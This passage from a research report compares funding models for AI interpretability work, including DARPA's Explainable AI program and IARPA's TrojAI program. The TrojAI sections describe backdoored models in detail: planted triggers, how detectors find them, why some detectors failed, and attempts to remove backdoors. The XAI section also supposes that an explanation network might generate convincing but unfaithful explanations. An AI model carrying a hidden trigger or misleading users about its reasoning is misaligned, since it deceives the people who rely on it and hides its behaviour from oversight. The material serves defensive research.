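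These comparisons are still far more informative than the totals often cited in budget debates. ITIF reports that by March 2021 ARPA-E had spent $2.6 billion on over 1,000 projects, of which 177 had attracted more than $4.9 billion in private funding. These figures don't show how much the same teams would have raised without ARPA-E. In the 2010 data, 40% of ordinary clean-technology startups later raised venture capital without the agency's help.

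### Copies that did poorly

The ARPA model has also had failures, including the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA), which Congress created in 2002 with a flexible mandate modeled on DARPA's. In 2007 HSARPA had $38 million, compared with $3.1 billion for DARPA. William Bonvillian, an expert on the DARPA model, told Congress that year that officials above HSARPA effectively made all of its investment and award decisions. According to the National Academies, the Department of Homeland Security limited HSARPA to conventional projects of moderate risk for most of the agency's existence.

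Before ARPA-E, the Department of Energy ran a similar but small division for novel, high-risk energy research from 1977 to 2000. Its budget was $10–11 million a year in the mid-1990s. The division followed the department's ordinary hiring rules and never achieved transformational results. Congress later gave ARPA-E a separate budget, a director who reports to the energy secretary, and freedom from civil service hiring rules.

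The usual explanation is that the earlier organizations lacked money and independence. Because they lacked both, nobody can tell which mattered more. The explanation also lets the model's supporters dismiss any failed copy as not a real ARPA. It would be more convincing if they named the necessary conditions before a new agency started. If the problem was money, HSARPA's budget might still be enough for an interpretability program, which would have one narrow goal rather than all of homeland security. A larger budget wouldn't help if the problem was a lack of independence.

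Formal independence may not be enough either, because staff may not use it. The US National Science Foundation once let its staff spend up to 5% of its budget on promising research without ordinary peer review. They used only about 0.6%, according to the Good Science Project, although an evaluation judged the resulting grants highly successful. ARPA-E's managers may find it easier to use their freedom because they leave after about three years and don't need a record of safe choices to advance at the agency. The foundation is one of the two agencies behind AI Forge, so it would be worth checking how much its staff there depart from reviewers' rankings.

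### Carrying the findings over to interpretability

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ARPA-E's early years, and the same few researchers produced much of it. ARPA-E also differs from DARPA in important ways. It has no military customer for its results, and it had about 15 program managers at the time of the 2017 assessment, compared with nearly 100 at DARPA. Causal studies of defense research are scarce too. The Good Science Project describes a paper by Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong on US Air Force research funding as the first causal analysis of a defense research program. The health agency ARPA-H and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began work only in the 2020s, so nobody can yet follow their projects for nine years, as the startup study did. There are no comparable studies of FROs.

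The findings on manager discretion are the most likely to apply to interpretability, because they concern how experts judge unusual proposals and have little to do with energy. Interpretability researchers disagree about basic goals, so a proposal for complete reverse engineering might get a 5 from an ambitious reviewer and a 1 from a pragmatic one. Ranking proposals by average score would tend to reject it, but a manager could fund it alongside a pragmatic project and see which produced the more useful tool. However, a manager who belonged to one camp might fund only that camp. A funder could guard against this by collecting outside reviews, as ARPA-E does, and requiring the manager to explain large departures from them.

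Stopping projects should also be possible in interpretability, though it may be harder to do well. ARPA-E's electric-car program asked for batteries that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram at a cost of $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, when the typical cost was $800–1,200. A manager could measure how far a prototype was from the target. Interpretability has few measures that researchers trust as much. But many of its experiments take weeks, so a manager might get useful evidence sooner than with a new battery and could stop a weak project before it had spent much.

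The results on patents and venture capital probably don't carry over to interpretability. A team that built an excellent open dictionary might publish one paper, file no patents and never start a company. Its project would look ordinary by ARPA-E's measures, even if a hundred research groups used the dictionary. A team that patented its method and kept the software private would score better but be less useful to the field. A funder evaluating an interpretability program would need a measure closer to the program's purpose, such as how many outside groups still use a tool two years after the funding ends. It would also need to track rejected applicants, because some might have built equally popular tools with other funding.

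## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017 to 2021

DARPA has already completed one ARPA-style program on explaining neural networks. Its Explainable AI (XAI) program ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid eleven teams to build AI systems that could explain their decisions to users. It had most features of the ARPA model, including a program manager, teams with competing approaches, a separate evaluator, and software that outsiders were supposed to adopt.

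### Goal and teams

David Gunning, the first program manager, presented the plan to prospective teams in August 2016. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) describes the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions and needs to know why it made them, when it is likely to fail, and when to trust it. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" because it wanted explanations that people could use, and because the teams were interested in the psychology of explanation. An accurate account of a model's computation that only other researchers could follow might satisfy an interpretability researcher, but it would not have been enough for DARPA.

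The program covered two kinds of task. In data analytics, a system searches huge collections of images, video and text and makes recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who has to decide which recommendations are false alarms. In autonomy, an operator sends a drone on missions, reviews its explanation of what it did, and decides which missions to give it next. Five teams worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy, and three on both.

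DARPA expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, since neural networks were often the most accurate models and the hardest to explain. It therefore funded several strategies. Some teams modified neural networks to learn more understandable features or to produce an explanation along with each answer. Others used models with a more readable structure, such as ones that represent causes and effects. Still others treated the model as a black box, varying its inputs, observing its outputs, and fitting a simpler model that behaved in roughly the same way.

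Each team combined machine learning researchers with specialists in human-computer interaction. Gunning expected 8–12 teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. Over four years, that comes to $3.2–8 million per team, compared with at most $2 million in CLARA, and about $35–88 million for eleven teams. A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), reviewed psychological research on explanation and developed ways to measure whether an explanation had worked. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

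### How the program scored an explanation

Gunning and Aha say that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but that the real test is whether an explanation helps a person. The program's main measures were as follows, with invented examples for an analyst who uses a system that finds trucks in video:

| Measure | Question | Example of a good result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | Does the user find the explanation clear and useful? | The analyst gives it a high rating |
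| Mental model | Does the user understand the system well enough to predict what it will do? | The analyst predicts that it will miss trucks at night |
| Task performance | Does the user do the job better? | The analyst rejects more false alarms |
| Appropriate trust | Does the user know when to rely on the system? | The analyst accepts its daytime results but checks the others |

Appropriate trust is different from more trust. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, an analyst accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. She rejects the other 10 wrong ones, so she makes 80 correct decisions. When every recommendation comes with a persuasive explanation, she accepts 78 right ones and 18 wrong ones. She trusts the system more but still makes 80 correct decisions. Better explanations might lead her to accept 76 right ones and 4 wrong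 ones. She would then accept 80 recommendations, as she did without explanations, but make 92 correct decisions.

The evaluation plan compared four conditions: the new system with its explanations, with no explanations, and with partial explanations, and a standard system that couldn't produce explanations. Comparing the first two shows whether the explanations help. The partial version helps identify which component matters, and the standard system shows whether a team gave up accuracy to make its model explainable.

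The program was less strict about the choice of task. Gunning had asked teams to avoid problems tailored to their own projects and planned a common set of test problems for the 30-month second phase. In the 18-month first phase, each team chose its own problem and ran its own experiments, using a template from the Naval Research Laboratory. One team worked on detecting pedestrians and another on recognizing activities in cooking videos, so comparing their scores would give little evidence of whose explanations were better. As in CLARA, teams could also choose tasks that suited their methods. To get comparable results from the start, an evaluator would need to have the common problems ready before the teams began.

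### Saliency maps and reward bars

Some of the program's most informative experiments came from Oregon State University. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants, and it gained points for hurting enemies and lost points for hurting friends.

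The first kind of explanation was a set of reward bars. The agent estimated the future score Q from taking action a in situation s as a sum of six parts, one for each type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

It then chose the action with the highest total. Suppose the agent predicts that attacking the northern fort will bring 120 points from damage to enemies and −30 from damage to friends, for a total of 90. For the southern fort, it predicts 150 and −80, for a total of 70. The agent would choose the northern fort, and the bars, unlike the totals, show that it would give up 30 points from damage to enemies to avoid losing another 50 from damage to friends.

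The second kind was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that most affect the model's output. To make one, the researchers changed a property of one object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the agent's estimates changed. The more the estimates changed, the brighter the object appeared on the map.

One group saw the bars, another saw the maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each participant predicted 14 of the agent's decisions, seeing any explanation only after each prediction, and then wrote a description of how the agent worked. The researchers scored the descriptions with a rubric. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, the bars had a clear benefit (p = 0.012), and the evidence that the maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

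The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. It had sometimes attacked friends at random while it was learning, and it still predicted that it would lose points this way after the random attacks had stopped. Only eight participants noticed, and all eight had seen the bars. Participants who had seen the maps were more likely to notice that the agent behaved recklessly when it was about to die.

The prediction results were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and didn't improve with practice. On some decisions, every group did worse than random guessing. On three others, accuracy was highest among people with no explanations and lowest among people with both. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some participants tried to use everything they had seen, while people without explanations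 predicted correctly using a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

An explanation could therefore improve one measure of a person's mental model without improving another. Part of the problem may be how predictions are scored. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues later argued that the traditional method can give misleading results. For example, if an agent rates two targets almost equally, a person who predicts it will choose the slightly lower-rated one may understand the agent well but still gets no credit. The researchers tried an alternative scoring method in a study of 69 people.

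### After-action review

The Oregon State team concluded that there was "no clear winner" among the explanations, according to its research summary, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues' *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. The team suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of the game. It therefore built another agent that predicted the results of possible moves and searched through them, as a chess program does, to play a custom game based on StarCraft II. In a study of 22 people, those who could see this search used the explanation to describe the agent's reasoning in 48 statements, compared with 20 from those who couldn't. This suggests that they used the explanation more, but not necessarily that they understood it correctly.

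The researchers noticed that each of these participants also had to invent a method for studying the explanations. The researchers borrowed one from the US Army, which developed the after-action review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. In the AI version, a person goes through the agent's decisions one at a time and answers set questions about what should have happened, what did happen, and why.

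In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the method on 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. They asked the participants to find ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. The flaws came from the agent's own mistakes, though the researchers exaggerated some that were too small to notice easily. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would gain two soldiers from a building that could produce only one per round.

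Both groups saw the same explanations. The 33 people using after-action review answered questions about what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the explanation before starting another. The other 32 only described what the agent had done and then searched however they liked.

| Average per person | With after-action review | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
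| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten flaws found (recall) | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a flaw (precision) | 18% | 12% |

The review method roughly tripled the share of flaws that people found, but people using it still missed more than three-quarters of them. Khanna and colleagues also say that people using the method were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the difference in probability was smaller. The method combined extra questions, a fixed order and optional labels, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

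The study also can't show whether the explanations helped, since nobody searched for flaws without them. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) recommends comparing explanations with relevant alternatives that involve no explanation, which would have answered this question. Still, the result is important for interpretability tools because participants did much better with a better procedure and the same software. A team that releases a feature dictionary might gain as much from working out how people should search it as from improving the features, and a procedure takes far less work to develop.

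### What the managers concluded

Matt Turek, who later led the program, reports a total of 12,700 study participants in the slide deck *Explainable AI (XAI)*. About 10,800 of them completed the experiments unsupervised, for example through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The slides cite an evaluation report from May 2019, two years into the program, so it is unclear whether the total includes participants in later studies.

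Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The Oregon State results fit parts of this summary. On four of the 14 decisions in the first study, at least 75% of people with no explanation predicted the agent's choice correctly, so explanations could help only a little.

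These conclusions are plausible, but the slides don't give any effect sizes, and the teams tested different explanations on different tasks. The preference for explanations is also weak evidence of success, because users may like an explanation that leads them to trust a wrong answer.

Some of the program's explanations were useful in other ways. Guided Zoom, a method from the University of California, Berkeley, checked whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence it had used in training, and revised the answer if not. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft, without users having to read anything. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained an algorithm's diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar examples. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm than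 at predicting the condition, which is useful for checking an algorithm but isn't the same as a better diagnosis. In a collaboration with TrojAI, another government program, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University helped people identify image classifiers with backdoors. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

### Help to users or faithfulness to the model

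XAI measured how much explanations helped users, whereas interpretability researchers more often try to measure faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation correctly describes why the model produced its output. An explanation can help users without being faithful. Suppose an image classifier recognizes boats mainly by the water around them. An explanation that mentions a hull and a mast would sound sensible and would help users predict the classifier's answer for most photos of boats. But it would be false, and users would be surprised when the classifier failed to recognize a boat on a trailer.

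Some of the program's methods carried this risk. One approach that Gunning and Aha describe trains a second neural network to generate explanations, much as other networks generate image captions, without explicitly identifying the features the first network uses. The second network could learn to generate what people find convincing. A user study would reveal the problem only if it included enough cases like the boat on the trailer.

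A faithful explanation can also be useless. The StarCraft agent's search is a complete record of how it chose each move, but it is far too large for a person to read, so the Oregon State team displayed only five of the twenty moves the agent had searched. Only tests on people could show whether this was a good selection.

The case for DARPA's approach is that an explanation nobody can use has no practical value, and that researchers easily overestimate how clear their own explanations are. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports that researchers in the wider field of explainable AI rarely demonstrate that their systems make AI more understandable to people. One practical objection is that user studies are slow, whereas a researcher can run an automatic test of faithfulness after every change to a method. The results of user studies also depend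 on the interface, the time limit and the difficulty of the task as well as on the explanation. A more basic objection applies to safety research, where the concern is that a model may behave well for the wrong reasons, and an explanation that reassured users without being true would be worse than none.

A program can test both whether explanations are faithful and whether they help people. AIhub suggests using cheap, imprecise tests to narrow down the methods, then running expensive studies with real users on the best ones. An interpretability program could test faithfulness first, then measure whether the tools that pass help a safety tester make better decisions. The hunt for flaws in the StarCraft agent comes close to measuring both at once, because participants got credit only for claims that were true of the agent. Testbeds with hidden goals work in much the same way. But when people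 fail to find the answer in these combined tests, the score doesn't show whether the tool was wrong or hard to use.

### What lasted

Most of the technical work is now of historical interest, but several teams studied the internals of neural networks in ways that resemble later interpretability research:

| Team | What it did | Closest method today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raytheon BBN, with MIT and others | Matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars | SAE features with written labels |
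| Charles River Analytics | Looked for chosen concepts inside a model, then added or removed them to measure their effect | Linear probes and steering |
| Oregon State | Trained a small network to extract a few features behind an agent's decisions, for experts to label | Sparse autoencoders |

The newer methods address problems that the older ones couldn't, such as superposition, which makes labeling single neurons work poorly in language models. The resemblance between the older and newer methods isn't evidence that XAI influenced the later work. The neuron-labeling project built on a method from 2015, two years before XAI began, and Gunning and Aha say that ways of linking concepts to parts of a network already existed when DARPA planned the program. XAI may have supported this line of research without changing its direction.

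DARPA required teams in the Explainable AI program to deliver software at the end and funded the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), which combines a searchable collection of the teams' contributions with a common software framework. Kitware, a software company that had worked on the Berkeley team, wanted the toolkit to gather four years of results in one public place and attract organizations that would use them. The company found a customer in the Department of Defense, whose JATIC program supplies tools for testing AI systems. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue developing XAITK and a second toolkit, which tests how robust AI systems are to changes in their input.

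The transition is real, since a user pays for XAITK's maintenance more than three years after the program ended, but it is much narrower than the original goal. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, XAITK now concentrates on computer vision, and its main product is a package for making saliency maps. XAITK's project page describes the intended users as data scientists and developers, whereas the program set out to help analysts and drone operators.

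The package also favors methods that treat the model as a black box because, according to the XAITK documentation, people who test AI systems may not have access to a model's internals. An interpretability program would face the same constraint with most of the leading commercial models. A defense tester who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs cannot use a feature dictionary. Before the tools were finished, the program's manager would need to find users who work with open-weight models or get testers access to the internals of closed ones.

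## IARPA's TrojAI program and its public testbed

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies, much as DARPA does for the military. Its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) program tested methods for detecting whether a finished model contains a backdoor. The evaluators built the test models themselves, so they knew which ones had backdoors and could score detectors automatically. DARPA's Explainable AI program, by contrast, needed thousands of participants to find out whether explanations helped people.

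IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that uses clothing to tell soldiers from civilians. A backdoored version might classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian but otherwise work normally. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor because testers wouldn't know to try the patch. An organization that buys or downloads a model usually can't examine its training data, so the program focused on inspecting the model itself.

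IARPA held a meeting for prospective teams in February 2019, called for proposals that May, and started work in 2020. In 2022 it extended the program and added the aim of removing backdoors without damaging the rest of the model. The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International led the research teams, which included several universities. The last set of test models dates from December 2024. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), is dated January 23, 2026. Kristopher Reese managed the program, and the research teams and evaluators wrote much of the report with him, so its detailed results are better evidence than its general statements about the program's success.

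### How a round worked

The evaluators came from three research laboratories and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. They produced 27 datasets containing 19,264 models, about half of which had backdoors. The models classified images, processed text, played simple games or detected malware. Some had only a few layers, while the largest had 9 billion parameters. The evaluators trained another 28,235 models but left them out because they either didn't meet the standards for release or weren't needed.

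A typical round of testing had six steps:

1. The evaluators trained a new set of models and divided it into training, test and holdout sets.
2. They published the training set, with labels showing which models had backdoors, and performers used it to develop detectors.
3. Each team packaged its detector so that it would run without help, and uploaded it to NIST.
4. NIST ran the detector on the test models, on a machine with no internet connection. The detector gave each model a probability of having a backdoor.
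5. NIST posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, and researchers outside the program could also enter.
6. The evaluators ran detectors on the holdout set to check whether teams had tuned them to the test set.

Performers never saw the test and holdout models, an arrangement known as sequestering. Reese and colleagues wanted automatic detectors, and a team with the test models could have examined the difficult ones by hand. Sequestering was harder than sending out the test models, since research software often breaks when its author isn't there to fix it, and NIST had to provide a small practice server for debugging. NIST also required official submissions to include a way of retraining the detector on new models, so that the software would remain useful after the round.

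The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models and 100 test models. A round on language models in April 2024 had 12 of each, partly because large models cost much more to train. The evaluators also deliberately provided fewer training models, because someone inspecting a downloaded model is unlikely to have hundreds of similar models already known to be clean or trojaned.

### Choosing the score

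The program first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes a wrong answer more if the detector was confident. If p is the probability that the detector gives to a backdoor, the penalty for one model is:

−ln(p) if the model has a backdoor

−ln(1 − p) if the model is clean

A detector that always answers 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned, the penalty is 2.3, and at 0.999 it is 6.9. A user who rejected every model above 0.5 would make the same mistake in both cases. Performers learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting the ones they submitted, which improved their scores without making them better at telling trojaned models from clean ones.

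The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. ROC-AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the models, so adjusting the probabilities without changing the ranking doesn't improve the score. But a buyer with a single model can't rank it against others and needs a calibrated probability, which ROC-AUC doesn't test. An interpretability program would face the same choice of measure for any tool that reports its confidence. It should probably try its measure in an early round before a go/no-go decision depends on it, because TrojAI's performers quickly found weaknesses that the evaluators had missed.

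### Two kinds of detector

Most of the successful detectors used one of two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between the parameters of clean and backdoored models. It is fast and doesn't require running the model, but it needs labeled models for training. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that reliably makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computation but produces a candidate trigger that a person can examine. The table shows the best reported ROC-AUC for each approach in selected rounds.

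| Round | Test models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding objects in images, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Finding objects in images, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | Not reported | 1.00 |

The perfect score on language models is limited evidence of the detector's accuracy because it covers only 12 models. A detector that classified 90% of such models correctly would still have a 28% chance of getting all 12 right (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

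The first two scores for weight analysis come from *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The detector resembles a linear probe, but its input is up to 1,000 of the model's most informative parameters instead of its activations. Most competitors designed a new method for each round, but this detector worked on images, text and games with few changes. It generally needed about 50 labeled training models.

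It isn't clear why the method works. Huster and colleagues found that the overall size of an image classifier's parameters predicted whether it had a backdoor no better than guessing, although one might expect larger parameters in a backdoored model because a small trigger has to have a large effect. But when they trained a detector on the size of each block of parameters separately, it was right 64% of the time, so the parameters did contain some information about the backdoor.

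In February 2023 the detector's ROC-AUC fell to 0.52, close to guessing, from 0.96 on the previous round of this kind. The test models in the February round came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers. A weight-analysis detector from ICSI scored 0.75, and trigger inversion from Purdue University's group scored 0.93. The first detector's drop is a good example of Leo Gao's concern about methods that work for unknown reasons. A user who looked only at its earlier score would have had no warning of the drop.

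### Overfitting

A detector overfits if it learns peculiarities of the models it has seen instead of general signs of a backdoor. To measure this, the evaluators ran detectors from each of three early image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One of Arm's teams did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on the models from the rounds before and after. The Purdue group's detectors generalized better with each round, although even the later ones were only reasonably good on some of the older models.

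The evaluators also compared several teams' scores on the training, test and holdout sets in the February 2021 round. The Purdue group's early submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the rest. Its next version did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it passed the threshold for beating the round. No team in this comparison did noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, which suggests that none had used repeated submissions to adjust its detector to the test models by trial and error. This is the most direct evidence that sequestering worked, though it comes from a single round.

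Later analysis showed that many detectors could handle different model architectures and data sources but were much more sensitive to ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Reese and colleagues conclude that teams had put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors to each round. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which supports the ARPA practice of funding competing approaches. However, combined detectors did not always keep their advantage on the holdout models.

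### Problems with the answer key

The evaluators knew which backdoors they had planted, but not everything else the models had learned. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields might learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural Trojans. A detector that flagged one in a model with no planted backdoor lost points for a false positive, even though it might have found a real flaw.

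False positives were a problem throughout the program. The evaluators tried to reduce them by making the models accurate and resistant to small changes in their inputs, and performers added filters to remove likely mistakes. An interpretability testbed would have the same problem if a tool found a real mechanism that nobody had planted. Its evaluators could let teams submit evidence for unexpected findings, but scoring would no longer be automatic because someone would have to judge that evidence.

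Test models can also make the task too easy. In the April 2024 round, the planted triggers and responses were fixed phrases, and a model would often complete a phrase when given its first word. The evaluators said this made the backdoors very easy to detect, and they changed their approach for later models. The four best detectors all had perfect scores. The evaluators also tested them on 12 language models that hadn't met the round's entry criteria because their backdoors were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a similar test with smaller question-answering models, the median score fell by less than 0.05.

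These results suggest that a testbed needs several kinds of hidden behavior, including some absent from the training set. The February 2023 round was probably the most informative in the table because it separated detectors that had looked equally good. But a round like that is harder to interpret when every detector fails, since the methods may be poor or the training models may not have been relevant.

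### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Late in the program, the evaluators also tested two interpretability tools. They first trained SAEs with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers of two question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor. Some features seemed easy to name, such as those for quantity, relative time and music. The evaluators wanted to know whether the SAEs had also learned a feature for the backdoor.

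They compared the features that were active in texts with and without the trigger. As a control, they used texts containing another word that was about as common as the trigger but had no special effect. For each comparison they calculated the overlap between two sets of features:

overlap = features in both sets ÷ features in either set

If one kind of text activates features 1, 2 and 3 and the other activates 2, 3 and 4, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. A backdoor feature should reduce the overlap in the backdoored model, but only when the real trigger is present. At several layers, the overlap was lower in the backdoored model than in the clean one, but this also happened with harmless texts. The evaluators therefore couldn't conclude that the SAEs had found the backdoor. Because the experiment used only one backdoored model, it is weak evidence against SAEs in general, but it shows that a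 dictionary with sensible labels can fail to reveal the behavior someone is looking for.

The probe experiment was larger and more successful. The evaluators had trained 209 language models for the April 2024 round, including many that they didn't use in it, and they studied the first 40. For each backdoor they collected texts with and without the trigger and recorded the activation vector at the end of each text. They labeled the backdoor as active if the text contained the trigger and the planted response appeared within the next 50 tokens (words or word fragments). The probe was the difference between two averages:

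d = average vector when active − average vector otherwise

score = d · x

Here x is the activation vector for a new text, and d is the probe's weight vector. For example, if the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then d is (2, 0). A text with the vector (2.5, 4) scores 5, and one with (1, 6) scores 2, so the first looks more like a text that activates the backdoor.

The evaluators trained a probe at every layer and took the best ROC-AUC for each backdoor. The mean was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. The result depended heavily on how the evaluators had trained the backdoor, with a mean of 0.998 for one method and 0.865 for the other. No other training choice they examined was strongly related to the probes' performance. They chose the best layer using the same test data they used to calculate the reported scores, so the scores may be too high, though probably only slightly, because most probes'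 performance leveled off after about the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

A probe might have done well just by recognizing the last word of the trigger. To check this, the evaluators repeated the experiment with that word added to the clean texts. Probes on the model's input then did no better than guessing, but probes on later layers worked about as well as before. The later activations therefore contained information about more than the final word.

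However, these probes can't perform TrojAI's original task. To train one, the evaluators needed labeled texts that activated the backdoor, and anyone who has those already knows that the model has a backdoor and what triggers it. Each probe was also trained and tested on the same backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe could find an unfamiliar one. The probes' ROC-AUC scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard scores either, because the probes ranked texts for a model with a known backdoor, while the leaderboard detectors ranked models without information about which ones had backdoors.

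Probes could still be useful after another method had found a likely trigger, for example to alert an operator when the backdoor became active or to help researchers find the layers involved. A milestone for an interpretability program would need to specify which job a tool had to do, because a probe with a score of 0.99 might be excellent for monitoring but useless for inspecting an unfamiliar model.

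### Removing backdoors

For the program's second aim, the evaluators created a measure called fidelity. Let A be the share of attempts in which the trigger works and C the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs:

fidelity = (A before − A after)/A before × (C after/C before)

Suppose a repair reduces the trigger's success rate from 90% to 18% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76%. The repair has removed 80% of the trigger's success and kept 95% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Multiplying the two prevents a team from getting a high score by destroying the backdoor along with the rest of the model. For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

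SRI's best method reached a fidelity of at least 0.94 on image classifiers. On language models, the highest score in a late December 2024 leaderboard was only 0.52. Even that score was inflated, because the leaderboard's average included clean models, which scored 1 if a method left them unchanged. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so a method that did nothing would have scored about 0.43.

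Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of trojans an unsolved problem. A repair can make a trigger less effective, but the defender can't be certain that nothing remains. Repairing a clean model can also make it worse for no benefit, so users have reason to want reliable detection first.

### The program's own verdict

In the executive summary, Reese and colleagues report that detectors for one kind of model often failed on another and took a lot of work to adapt, and that weight analysis became less effective as models grew. They describe the traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger doesn't have to be a particular phrase.

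The perfect scores from April 2024 don't contradict this, because that round was so limited. It used fixed phrases and had 12 test models, which were small compared with the leading commercial ones. The final report's areas for future research include reasoning models, AI agents and models with more than seven billion parameters. TrojAI produced good detectors for many of the problems that its evaluators set, but not a general tool for certifying that a new language model is safe.

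The program also attracted less outside participation than its organizers had hoped, although outsiders did use its data. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Reese said that the Alan Turing Institute, which wasn't part of the program, had used TrojAI data to develop defenses for AI systems trained by trial and error. He also credited the program's teams with just over 150 publications. An outside group could download the models and publish its results without packaging a detector for NIST, which may partly explain why the datasets were more popular than the leaderboard. An interpretability program that wanted outsiders to take blind tests might have to help them with the engineering.

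The plan for transition was less definite. Reese told SIGNAL Media he hoped some organization would become an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, testing them before the government bought them, but he didn't name one that had agreed to do it. He also hoped companies would develop antivirus software for models. By comparison, XAI's toolkit had a specific customer in the Department of Defense, though for a much narrower use than DARPA had planned.

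### Sequestered models for interpretability

TrojAI's testing arrangement would probably be more useful to an interpretability program than its detectors. When a separate team keeps the answers hidden, it is much harder for researchers to pick examples that favor their own explanations. The team can also control what information investigators receive. This would have helped in the hidden-goal experiment Google DeepMind described, where investigators got clues from some training documents.

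The main difficulty is that TrojAI deliberately excluded human judgment. This made sense for a program aimed at automatic scanning, but interpretability researchers often look at a result, form a hypothesis and then decide what to try next. In the collaboration between TrojAI and Explainable AI, a person with an interactive tool did better than automatic detectors alone. A sequestered test that accepted only finished software would have excluded that approach.

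An interpretability program could instead give investigators supervised access to a hidden model for a fixed time. They could run the model and inspect its activations but not see its training data or copy its parameters. This would be more expensive than TrojAI's system, because people take longer than software and each investigator could attempt each model only once. The program could reduce the cost by first scoring automatic tools on many small models, then having people test the best tools on a few large ones.

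Somebody also has to keep producing test models. NIST could reuse its image classifiers for years, but a hidden model loses its value as a blind test once the answer becomes public. Tests on a small language model from 2024 may also reveal little about the systems that safety researchers now need to inspect. A funder would therefore have to budget for new models and a working test server after the research teams had finished, or the testbed would become a historical dataset.

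## Focused research organizations: design and record

A focused research organization (FRO) does all its work within one organization, whereas TrojAI spread its work over several. Most existing FROs come from Convergent Research, which started in 2021. The most relevant to interpretability is the Lean FRO, which develops free software for checking mathematical proofs. Academic researchers and AI companies use the software.

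### The design

The idea came out of neuroscience. According to MIT, Sam Rodriques described it in the last chapter of his PhD thesis in 2019, and Adam Marblestone then interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and found the same funding gap. In their 2020 proposal, Rodriques and Marblestone asked the next US administration to create 16 FROs for about $1 billion. Each would get $25–75 million over five to seven years, with a yearly budget roughly ten times that of a typical academic grant. Its core staff would work full-time under a chief executive or chief technology officer. Academics could advise it but not join the core team part-time.

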